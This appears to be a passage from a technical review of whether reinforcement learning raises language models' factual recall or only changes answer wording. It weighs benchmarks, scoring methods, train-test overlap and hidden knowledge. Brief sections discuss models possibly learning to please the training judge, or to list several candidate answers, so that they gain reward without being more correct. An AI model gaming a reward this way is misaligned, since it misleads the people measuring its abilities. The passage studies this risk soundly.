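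Ma and Hewitt's two baselines show that wording and recall can change separately. Reasoning-SFT raised Ex-Recall on TriviaQA by 3.7 points but left the share of recalled answers in exact form at 61%. The best version of plain SFT recalled less than half as many answers as the original model, but about 82% of those it recalled were in exact form (an EM of 21.6% and a recall score of 26.3%).

Some of the improvement clearly goes beyond wording. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model correctly answered "Rudyard Kipling". However, Ma and Hewitt picked this example from questions that only the trained model got right, so it doesn't show how common such corrections are.

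### The step-by-step cue after training

When Ma and Hewitt also added "think step-by-step" to the trained model's prompt, EM fell and Ex-Recall rose. The table gives each score without and then with the cue, and asterisks again mark significant changes.

| Test | EM | Ex-Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 → 62.1 (−1.5*) | 70.0 → 70.6 (+0.6*) |
| Natural Questions | 18.2 → 15.1 (−3.1*) | 34.9 → 36.5 (+1.6*) |
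| HotpotQA | 17.0 → 14.6 (−2.4*) | 27.6 → 28.2 (+0.6) |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 → 3.1 (−0.2) | 4.1 → 4.2 (+0.1) |

The weights are the same in both conditions, so the model stores the same facts. Yet on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the cue significantly harms recall according to one measure and significantly helps it according to the other. On HotpotQA, only the fall in EM is significant.

The most likely explanation is that the cue to think step by step makes the model write more. Its average reasoning trace grew from 104 to 116 tokens on Natural Questions and from 188 to 211 on HotpotQA. More reasoning may help the model recall a few more facts, but the cue may also lead it to add an explanation to its final answer, which then fails exact match. Part of the Ex-Recall gain could therefore come from longer answers having more chances to contain the reference.

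The habit of answering briefly may also depend on the prompt. Chang and colleagues found a related effect in mathematics when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its answers in a box, then asked it to write them after a row of hash signs instead. The original model did so in 95% of its responses. After training, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. On harder problems, one of the trained models scored 10.4 points lower than the original when only answers in the requested format counted, but almost the same when either format was accepted.

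In that experiment the trained habit was too strong, whereas the cue seems to have weakened a trained habit. But both results show that changing the prompt can lower a strict score even when the model gives as many right answers.

### Significance on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, training raised both exact match (EM) and Ex-Recall, but only the EM gain was significant. Out of 4,326 questions, the number answered correctly rose from about 78 to 143 by EM and from about 151 to 177 by Ex-Recall.

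McNemar's test compares gains with losses. Better wording produces few losses, because when a model learns to give only the answer instead of a full sentence, many answers become exact matches and hardly any stop being exact matches. Changes in what the model recalls produce both gains and losses. A net gain of 26 questions would fail to reach statistical significance only if roughly 175 or more questions changed, for example 101 newly right and 75 newly wrong. The trained model would then have failed on about half of the questions the original got right.

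These counts are approximate because the published scores are rounded. So much turnover suggests that many of the correct answers on SimpleQA were correct by luck. Ma and Hewitt sampled the answers at random rather than always choosing the most likely token, so even the original model would have got a somewhat different set of questions right on a second try. The results therefore give good evidence that the model learned to word its answers differently on SimpleQA, but very little evidence that it recalled more.

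### Correct answers that Ex-Recall misses

Part of the Ex-Recall gain may also come from answer wording, since a correct answer such as "NZ" still counts as wrong if it does not contain the reference answer.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many right answers exact match rejects. They graded the answers of 12 systems to 301 Natural Questions items by hand, using a search engine where necessary. One of the systems was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that answered from memory. They tested it once with only the question and once with 64 example questions and answers in the prompt:

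| InstructGPT | EM | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 |

Adding examples to the prompt, with no further training, raised EM by 21.3 points but human-graded accuracy by only 4.4. Most of the EM gain must therefore have come from showing the model what an answer should look like. A few examples in the prompt might also have produced much of GPT-OSS-20B's EM gain, so they would have been a useful baseline.

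Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Half of them meant the same as the reference, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Another 15% gave a different level of detail. Only about 10% were sentences that contained the reference word for word, the kind of answer that Ex-Recall is sure to rescue. It would rescue some of the others, but not "B. R. Ambedkar" if the key has only the full name. (Most of the systems gave short answers, so sentences are probably more common among GPT-OSS-20B's rejected answers.)

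A model could therefore raise its Ex-Recall by learning which names and how much detail an answer key uses. For example, *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) describes a question about where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama is headquartered. The key might list "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", so "London" would count as wrong. A model that could already give both the city and the building would score higher by learning to answer with the building, without recalling anything new. This matters less on TriviaQA, which accepts many alternative names.

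Brevity can also lower Ex-Recall. "Camping World Stadium in Orlando, Florida" matches a key that lists either the stadium or the city, but the stadium's name alone matches only a key that lists the stadium. The 9.9 points on TriviaQA could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much recall improved. I expect the error to be small compared with the 17.2 points that the identity assigns to wording, but the two scores aren't enough to confirm that.

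### Exact match or a judge as the reward

An LLM judge should be less sensitive to wording than either measure. Yang and colleagues repeated their Natural Questions runs with exact match in place of the judge as the reward. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Exact-match reward | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 32.1 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 24.2 | 36.9 |
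| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

Training with the exact-match reward added 1 to 4 points, while training with the judge reward added 13 to 16. If the larger gain had come mainly from learning to give short answers worded like the answer key, the models should have learned that at least as well from the exact-match reward. They also had less to learn about brevity than GPT-OSS-20B did, because their prompt already asked for a single, concise answer. This is fairly good evidence that the judge-reward gain did not come just from matching the key's wording.

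Scarce rewards under exact match, which Yang and colleagues blame, are probably only part of the explanation. Jin and colleagues asked a Qwen2.5 model of the same size for direct answers to Natural Questions, and it scored 13.4% by exact match. Exact matches would therefore have been less common than answers the judge accepts, but not extremely rare.

An exact-match reward can also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a model answers the bungee question five times, with "New Zealand" once, "NZ" twice and "Australia" twice, and the key has only "New Zealand". The advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are:

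| Answer | Exact-match reward | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (once) | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| NZ (twice) | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Australia (twice) | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Training with exact match makes "NZ" less likely, just as it does "Australia", while training with the judge reinforces all three correct answers. Ma and Hewitt give half credit to answers that contain the reference, which avoids penalizing some correct answers for their wording, though it would not help "NZ". This half credit may be one reason they got a substantial gain without a judge, along with TriviaQA's longer lists of accepted names.

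### The judge's errors before and after training

Using the same judge for training and testing creates another risk, because the model may learn to give answers that this judge prefers. Yang and colleagues' comparison of the judge with human graders covered 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The answers came from Llama and Qwen models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Five other language models graded them too. The table shows how many answers each grader accepted:

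| Grader | Before (of 100) | After (of 100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56 | 64 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the judge in training) | 45 | 59 | +14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | +8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | +6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | +9 |

None of the six judges accepted an answer that the humans had rejected, and Qwen's agreement with the humans rose from 89% to 95%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned to exploit the judge. The audit does make it unlikely that the judge accepted many wrong answers.

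But the rise in agreement is itself a reason for caution. The judge wrongly rejected 11 right answers from before training and only 5 from after. Since it made no errors in the other direction,

judge's gain = human gain + (wrong rejections before − wrong rejections after) = 8 + (11 − 5) = 14

Part of the measured gain may come from answers that are easier to grade. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained models give more definitive answers, but they treat this as a sign that the judge is reliable.

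Applying the judge's error rates to the main results shows how much they could matter. The judge accepted 45 of 56 right answers before training (80%) and 59 of 64 after (92%). Over the four combinations of model and test in the audit, average accuracy according to the judge rose from 41.1% to 52.6%, or 11.5 points. Dividing by the acceptance rates gives 51.2% and 57.0%, a gain of only about 6 points.

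This calculation uses a small sample, and the difference between the two acceptance rates is not statistically significant. If the judge accepted about 87% of right answers throughout, the true gain would be about 13 points, slightly more than the judge measured. The audit's human-graded gain of 8 points is also very uncertain, with a margin of roughly 13 points either way. The audit is therefore too uncertain to establish or rule out that half the gain is wording.

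Other research supports the choice of judge. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B's grades correlated more strongly with human grades than two other judges' grades did, and exact match had the weakest correlation. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that text matching ranked models differently from human graders on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Long answers are harder to judge. Kamalloo and colleagues found unsupported statements in 47 of the 86 zero-shot InstructGPT answers that humans had marked wrong. One LLM judge accepted 30 of those 47 as correct, while GPT-4 accepted 9. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a weak judge used as the reward may accept overlong wrong answers and so teach a model to write them. The short answers in Yang and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this problem.

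### Answer format in mathematics and multiple-choice tests

Researchers have measured the effect of answer format more carefully in mathematics and multiple-choice tests than in factual recall. Their estimates of how much of the gain comes from format range from almost none to nearly all.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models trained on mathematics with their originals on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Many public scoring programs look for the answer in a box, and the trained models used the box more often than the originals did. Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that also read answers stated in the text. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Across all the comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, format accounted for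 only about 2% of the gain, because the original model already used the box when asked.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 64.3 points by a strict measure and 4.6 by a lenient one. Human graders put the gain in right answers at 2 to 5 points, but they graded too few responses to rule out zero gain.

By contrast, *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) found that five scorers, including exact match and two LLM judges, gave similar results in mathematics. Gains ranged from 28 to 33 points, and the scorers' estimates for any one model differed by at most 1.1 points. Their scores for the original model were also close, between 61% and 65%. However, Fetanat used pass@32, which requires only one acceptable answer in 32. A model that rarely uses the expected format can still pass, so this measure hides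 much of the effect that Lyu and Chang's team found.

Format matters most when the original model often gives right answers in a form that the scorer rejects. For example, GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of more than 23 points between EM and Ex-Recall on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions before training.

Format may also improve earlier in training than accuracy does. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At first, its use of the required answer format rose from 9% to 53% of responses and its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short training run may therefore mostly improve format even when a longer one would also improve the answers.

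### A measurement that would settle the split

The most direct test would be to have people grade the original and trained models' answers to the same questions without knowing which model wrote each one. Chang and colleagues' procedure would suit this well. Their graders recorded the final answer in each response before seeing the reference answer and judging whether the response was correct. For factual questions, graders should also be free to accept correct answers missing from the answer key.

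This test would require no new training for GPT-OSS-20B, since Ma and Hewitt have published their weights and evaluation logs. A sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions would mean grading 2,000 answers, one from each model per question. If one model was right and the other wrong on 300 of the questions, the margin of error on the gain would be about 3.4 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 10 points from one of 5. Yang and colleagues' models need the same test, with enough answers from before and after training to measure the judge's errors separately at each stage.

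Human grading would show how many more right answers the trained model gives, but not whether feedback on correctness caused the increase. A control run that rewards any short answer in the required tags, right or wrong, could test that. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used a similar control, rewarding any answer that the scoring program could read. If EM rose by about 17 points on TriviaQA and human-graded accuracy stayed the same, the split in the first table would be about right. If human-graded accuracy rose too, some of the apparent gain in recall would also come from practice at giving short answers.

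## Whether training adds facts or makes stored facts easier to reach

If human graders confirm that a model gives more right answers after training, it may have learned the extra facts from the training questions, or it may have stored them in pre-training and become better at producing them. Most teams in this field favour the second explanation. The simplest alternative is that the model memorized answers from the training questions, because public test sets repeat many questions from their own training sets.

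### Questions that appear in both training and test sets

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured this repetition. Annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with up to 50 training questions each that had similar answers. They found duplicates in the training set for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA. Most duplicates differed by only a word or two. The training set contained the answers to 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA, though sometimes as answers to different questions.

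*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) gives an example of a test question, "who got the first nobel prize in physics", that matches a training question, "who won the first nobel prize in physics". Fan and colleagues trained their models partly on Natural Questions and illustrated Self-Search RL with a question about the same fact.

Duplicates can have a large effect on scores. Lewis and colleagues split the Natural Questions results of several systems by type of overlap. These are exact-match scores in per cent:

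| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying from the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows the results of a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. Overall, the program did as well as BART after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same questions.

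Overlap may also explain why, in Search-R1, SFT beat reinforcement learning on Natural Questions but lowered the TriviaQA score. Memorizing Natural Questions answers helps a model with the repeated questions in that test, but not with TriviaQA. When Yang and colleagues removed the repeated questions, SFT changed the Natural Questions scores of their three models by only −0.7 to +2.6 points.

To identify test questions to remove, a program first found up to ten training questions close in meaning to each test question. Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether any of those training questions asked for the same fact about the same subject. This removed 511 of 11,313 test questions from TriviaQA (4.5%), 310 of 3,610 from Natural Questions (8.6%), 322 of 9,011 from PopQA and 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA.

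These shares are far below a third, but the models trained on only 10,000 questions from each of the two larger sets, about an eighth of what was available. Lewis and colleagues found that each repeated question in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates. A random eighth of the training set should therefore contain duplicates of between 4% and 10% of the test questions, and the 8.6% removed falls within that range.

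Some closely related questions remained. The instructions to Qwen treat "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" as a new fact even if the model has trained on a question about who created Hermione Granger. Such pairs are probably too rare to explain gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions.

Ma and Hewitt don't mention removing overlaps between TriviaQA's training and test questions. They trained on about 40,000 questions, roughly half of the usual training set. If a third of the test questions have a duplicate in the full set, at least 17% probably had one in this half. The original model failed on about 40% of the test questions. If it failed equally often on the duplicated ones, memorizing all of them would have added about 7 points, compared with the 9.9 points the model gained.

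The true contribution is probably much smaller, because the model saw few questions twice and the training never showed it an answer. The model's Ex-Recall also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, where duplicates of TriviaQA questions should be much less common. But the TriviaQA gain is less certain than the paper suggests. It would be easy to check, since Lewis and colleagues labelled which of 1,000 TriviaQA test questions have duplicates, and Ma and Hewitt released their model. About 660 have none, which is enough to measure the gain to within about 4 points.

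### What a right-or-wrong reward can teach

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct answer, but reinforcement learning rewards the model only when one of its own attempts is correct. This makes reinforcement learning a poor way to add facts. Suppose a model does not know who composed a piece of music and picks from 10,000 equally likely names. In Yang and colleagues' training, it would get 40 attempts, five in each of eight passes. The chance that any of them is right is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and if none is right, the model learns nothing from the question.

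Training can add new facts when a question has few possible answers. A model that guesses the colour of a flag will soon guess correctly, and training will then make that answer more likely. But learning the answer to a training question doesn't help the model answer a test question about a different flag.

Gains on new questions must therefore come from a more general change. The model may have become better at recalling facts it already stores, or better at guessing.

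### Which wrong answers training corrects

If training improves access, it should help most with facts that the model could almost produce already. Yang and colleagues tested this on the Natural Questions test items that each untrained model got wrong with greedy decoding. They grouped these questions by accessibility and counted how many the trained model answered correctly:

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Answered correctly after training |
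|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The rate also rose with accessibility on TriviaQA. (It may seem strange that a model can fail a question it gets right in more than half of its samples. This can happen when right answers have several wordings. If a model says "New Zealand" 30% of the time, "NZ" 25% and "Australia" 40%, greedy decoding picks "Australia".)

The pattern fits the access explanation, but it is weak evidence by itself. Almost any change to a model would correct more of the answers that were nearly right than of those that were far off, because the former need only a small change. Random changes would also turn many right answers into wrong ones. Yang and colleagues report only the corrections, but overall accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points, so the corrections far outnumbered the losses.

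The first row is the most surprising, because none of these test questions appeared in training and the correct answer had never come up in 128 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had stored some of these facts very weakly. This is possible, since an answer with a 1% chance per sample will be missing from 128 samples about 28% of the time.

A model can also get a right answer in this row through a lucky guess or a change of wording. Wording matters because the judge rejected about a fifth of right answers in the audit of the untrained models. If a model always names the city when the answer key lists the building, all 128 samples may count as wrong. If training then leads it to name the building, the result will look like a recovered fact. Human graders could check how often this happens by reading only a few hundred of these answers.

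### Pass@k before and after training

Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k samples, for k up to 256. With one or two samples, the trained models matched scores that the untrained models often needed 16 or 32 samples to reach. The gap narrowed substantially on all three tests (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) as k approached 256.

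A simple calculation shows why better access would produce such curves. Suppose the untrained model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer in each sample, and training raises this to 50%. The chance of at least one right answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Samples | Before training (p = 5%) | After training (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 75% |
| 16 | 56% | almost 100% |
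| 32 | 81% | almost 100% |
| 256 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If training had added many facts the model had never stored, the trained model should have kept a clear lead at 256 samples.

However, a model given 256 attempts can name many countries or years, and one will often be right by luck. The untrained model's score at k = 256 therefore overstates what it has stored. The curves also show only totals, so they would still meet if training had added some facts and made the model lose about as many others. A question-by-question comparison would show whether this happened.

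### Training on questions the model never got right

Yang and colleagues next asked which training questions were the most useful. They sorted the TriviaQA and Natural Questions training sets by accessibility, trained a separate model on each part, and calculated how much of the full improvement it achieved:

share recovered = (accuracy with the subset − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all the data − accuracy before)

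They cut the three single subsets to the same size, so that none had an advantage from more data. They left out questions with one or two correct samples, which are hard to tell apart from noise. These are the averages over three models and two datasets:

| Training questions | Correct samples out of 128 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never right | 0 | 83% |
| Sometimes right | 3–64 | 70% |
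| Mostly right | 65 or more | 31% |
| Never right and sometimes right together | 0 or 3–64 | 100% |

The experiment shows that training on fewer than about 2,000 questions, if they are hard enough, can produce most of the gain from training on 10,000. According to the paper's abstract, the hardest questions, about 18% of the data, "drive" about 83% of the gain. This does not mean that the other 82% of the data contributed only 17%, because the gains from training on each of the three subsets alone add up to 184% of the full gain.

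The model can learn from even the hardest questions because it makes 40 attempts at each one. If the correct answer has a 0.5% chance per attempt, it will turn up at least once in 18% of such questions. A group of attempts with no correct answer gives no training signal, but a rare correct answer has a large effect. In a group of five, a single correct answer has an advantage of +2 after division by the standard deviation, whereas each of four correct answers has +0.5. In all three models, the average reward on the hardest subset started near zero and rose steadily.

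The rising reward doesn't prove that the model was retrieving those particular facts. The trained models also improved on zero-accessibility test questions they hadn't practised, so part of the rise could have come from the same general improvement.

### A general habit of answering

A model might improve on new questions by learning how to answer trivia, without gaining better access to stored facts. For example, it might learn to commit to a specific name, match the type of answer the question calls for and choose common answers when unsure.

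Three rough estimates indicate how much such habits add to scores on Natural Questions. The first comes from training on questions that the model mostly got right beforehand. There are few hidden facts to bring out in these questions, yet the training recovered 31% of the full gain, or about 4 to 5 points if that average applies to this dataset. The second comes from the exact-match reward, which also teaches brief answers of the expected type and added 1 to 4 points. The third comes from SFT, which shows the model thousands of typical answers directly and raised the score by at most 2.6 points.

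A habit of answering therefore probably accounts for only a few of the 13 to 16 points gained on Natural Questions. The estimates are imprecise because SFT can overfit and exact match penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

The rest of the gain is consistent with better access to stored facts, though nobody has identified exactly what the model learns. It must be a skill that works on facts that the reinforcement learning did not cover. One guess is that training makes the model rely more on a weak memory of the specific subject and less on an answer that would suit many similar questions.

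### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

In their controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on rare facts and tested them on common ones, to separate easier access to stored facts from exposure to the test facts. For Qwen3-8B, they used 731 training questions and 208 test questions. They counted a fact as common if its subject and answer appeared close together more than 100 times in Dolma, a large public collection of pre-training text, and as rare if they never did. Qwen's own training text isn't public, so these counts only roughly indicate how often each fact appeared in it.

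Qwen3-8B answered only 21 test questions correctly after reinforcement learning (10.1%) and 2 after SFT (0.96%). The 95% confidence intervals, about 7% to 15% and 0.3% to 3.4%, don't overlap, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

The starting score of 0% is less meaningful, because the team selected questions that the model had failed three times, and some of those failures were bad luck. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, it will fail three times in a row with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Most such questions would get into the test set, and the untrained model would answer about a tenth of them correctly on its next attempt. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for bad results tends to do better the next time even if nothing has changed.

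Zhang and colleagues don't report a fourth run of the untrained model, which would have measured this effect with little extra compute. The SFT model's low score is only a rough substitute, because SFT may have made the model worse than the original. A gentler control, trained once on the original model's own correct answers, scored 2.4%. The final test also used the model's most likely answer, and a model whose most likely answer is right would seldom get the question wrong three times. Luck therefore probably explains at most two or three of the ten points.

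Guessing is harder to exclude. The test set had 100 questions about composers, but 25 others asked for an occupation, a religion, a sport or a country, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. Only 21 answers were correct in total, so it matters how many came from those 25 questions, but the paper doesn't give a breakdown.

The reward may also have encouraged long answers that named several candidates, because it gave full credit if any accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response. If the team scored the test in the same way, some of the 21 could be lists that happened to include the right name. The SFT model had learned to give a single answer, so it would not have had this advantage.

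If the facts in the reinforcement learning training set were absent from the model's pretraining data, the model could earn rewards only by guessing. Correct guesses are quite possible for the 161 questions about the genre of a work. The model may instead have learned some of the facts from text that isn't in Dolma. Either way, the training could not have taught it the test answers, which involved different kinds of relation. But it could have taught the model to guess more readily as well as to retrieve stored facts better.

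The larger model, Qwen3-30B, also improved far more with reinforcement learning than with SFT. The similar results from both models make a chance finding less likely, but both tests have the same weaknesses in selection and scoring. The experiment is moderate evidence that reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to reach. The evidence would be much stronger if the untrained model were rerun and the score accepted only one answer.

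### Prompts and internal activity

A change of prompt can't add facts, so it gives cleaner evidence that a model stores facts it doesn't always recall. Zhang and colleagues asked Kimi-K2.5, with thinking turned off, to describe medical billing codes in a multiple-choice test. When they told it to recall the code hierarchy first, the share of questions it got wrong in all three runs fell from 29% to 6%, and the share it got right in all three rose from 60% to 78%. As with DeepSeek-V3, the model must already have stored much of what it needed. This shows that there is hidden knowledge for reinforcement learning to reach, but not that reinforcement learning has the same effect as the prompt.

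The team also looked inside Qwen2.5-32B and its further-trained versions. For 100 medical codes, they gave each model a question about the code and, separately, a statement containing the answer. They recorded the list of numbers that each layer of the network produced at the last token, and compared it with the base model's list using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The reasoning version averaged 0.950 for questions and 0.961 for statements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its stored facts intact.

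This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The difference between 0.950 and 0.961 is small, and it is almost the same for the ordinary instruction-following version (0.966 and 0.976). The statements also contain the answer, so a model can process them much as before whether or not it could have produced the answer itself.

### How many stored facts models fail to recall

Better access can help only if models store many facts that they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such facts there are. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight answers per question.

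To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. They counted a fact as stored, or "encoded", if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct. The model answered without separate thinking, so that it had less opportunity to work out the answer.

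To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without the passage. Two were in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. Obscure facts were harder to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

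The definitions make the gap look larger than it is. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to store 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and recall only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. On questions in the original direction only, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so it failed to recall about 17% of them rather than a quarter or more.

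The passages, which have a median length of 100 words, may also help a model infer an answer that it would not otherwise know. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage. Among the models designed to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that counted as stored but that the models couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that didn't count as stored. That difference suggests that the passage test does measure something about memory.

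Smaller models are more likely to lack the facts altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments on recall used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which probably lack many of the facts in their tests. This may be especially true of SimpleQA. The largest models therefore have more to gain from better access to stored facts, but Calderon and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show how much reinforcement learning could improve that access.

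### Invented facts

The near-zero scores on FictionalHot, Li and colleagues' test of invented facts, are evidence against the idea that models learn to infer answers from the form of a question. After reinforcement learning without search, the 3-billion-parameter model and the larger model both scored 0.3%. Models that had learned to search scored higher, at 3.0% to 6.1%, because the team had added documents about the invented facts to the search collection.

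But the test is less able to detect ordinary guessing than it seems. GPT-5 changed the answers as well as the names, for example by giving an invented album a new release date, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for a near miss. Guesses that favour famous people or common answers could therefore raise scores on real questions without raising them on the altered ones.

The near-zero score also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can teach new facts, because the invented facts were not in the training data either. To test that, researchers would have to include questions about some of those facts in training. A model with no search engine would almost never guess the answers, so training would have almost no correct answers to reinforce.

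### Planting facts before training

A better experiment would control what the model has stored. Researchers could invent several thousand people, each with a birthplace, an occupation and an employer. They would add texts containing a random half of these facts to a small model's pre-training data and leave out the rest. They would then train the model with reinforcement learning on ordinary trivia questions and test it on both halves, using the same question templates.

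The model should improve only on the facts it had read if training improves access to stored facts, but equally on both halves if training teaches guessing, since both halves have the same types of answer. Random selection would also avoid the regression to the mean that can occur when test questions are chosen because the model failed them. The researchers could vary how many texts mention each fact to see how weakly a model can store a fact and still learn to produce it.

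An easier test would be to apply the passage test to the open models that Yang and colleagues used, as they were before reinforcement learning, with the Wikipedia pages that come with Natural Questions. The most informative cases would be the 6% to 13% of questions that the models answered correctly after training despite failing all 128 attempts before it. If the original models could complete most of those facts from the passage, but far fewer of the facts needed for questions they still got wrong after training, the new correct answers would be hard to explain as lucky guesses.

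## Which part of the training produces the gain

Reinforcement learning may make stored facts easier to reach, but researchers disagree about which parts of the training matter. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways. The model often writes a reasoning trace before answering, it learns from its own answers instead of reference answers, it keeps producing new answers as it improves, and its wrong answers also affect the update.

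### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, in *Thinking to Recall*, measured the effect of a reasoning trace without further training. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so each model had the same stored facts in both modes. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, a set of template questions. They limited the EntityQuestions half to question types with many possible answers, such as who wrote a given book, to make guessing harder. They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode.

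Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gap often grew with the number of samples, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled in places. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the benefit as a weighted average of the relative gains for every k from 1 to 100:

Ω = Σ [ k × (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ] / Σ k

The factor k gives more weight to large numbers of samples. Ω was higher for weaker models, which the team takes as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. But relative gains tend to be larger when the starting score is low, so part of the difference may come from the formula.

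Reasoning does not seem to help by breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning helped about as much with simple questions as with complex ones, although there were too few complex ones for a precise comparison.

Calderon and colleagues describe three ways thinking could help. The model may give more varied answers and so find the right one more often over many attempts, it may work out the answer from related facts, or the trace may help it recall a stored fact that the question alone did not bring out. More varied answers could raise pass@100 without improving the model's access to knowledge. But reasoning also made single answers more accurate, which greater variety would not be expected to do.

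### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to investigate what in the trace improves accuracy. They replaced each trace with "Let me think" repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Meaningless text can help because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If 500 tokens of filler come before the answer, the model can use the results of computation at all 500 positions. The model might also work better in reasoning mode because its developers trained it more in that mode. To test this explanation, the team inserted "Let me think" only once. The long filler did better than the single phrase, so the extra computation matters. But on SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew only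 up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

With real traces, accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. These figures leave out 25 and 39 questions, so the comparison is approximate, but filler provided most of the benefit of reasoning for single answers. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the content of the trace, but they base this on pass@k, where filler never matched real reasoning.

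To test the effect of the traces' content, they had a second model list the facts stated in each trace. They removed facts that only repeated the question and statements that directly gave its answer. Gemini then received the list, either in place of the trace or as extra context with reasoning off. In both cases, it did considerably better than with filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, the list in place of the trace worked as well as the full trace.

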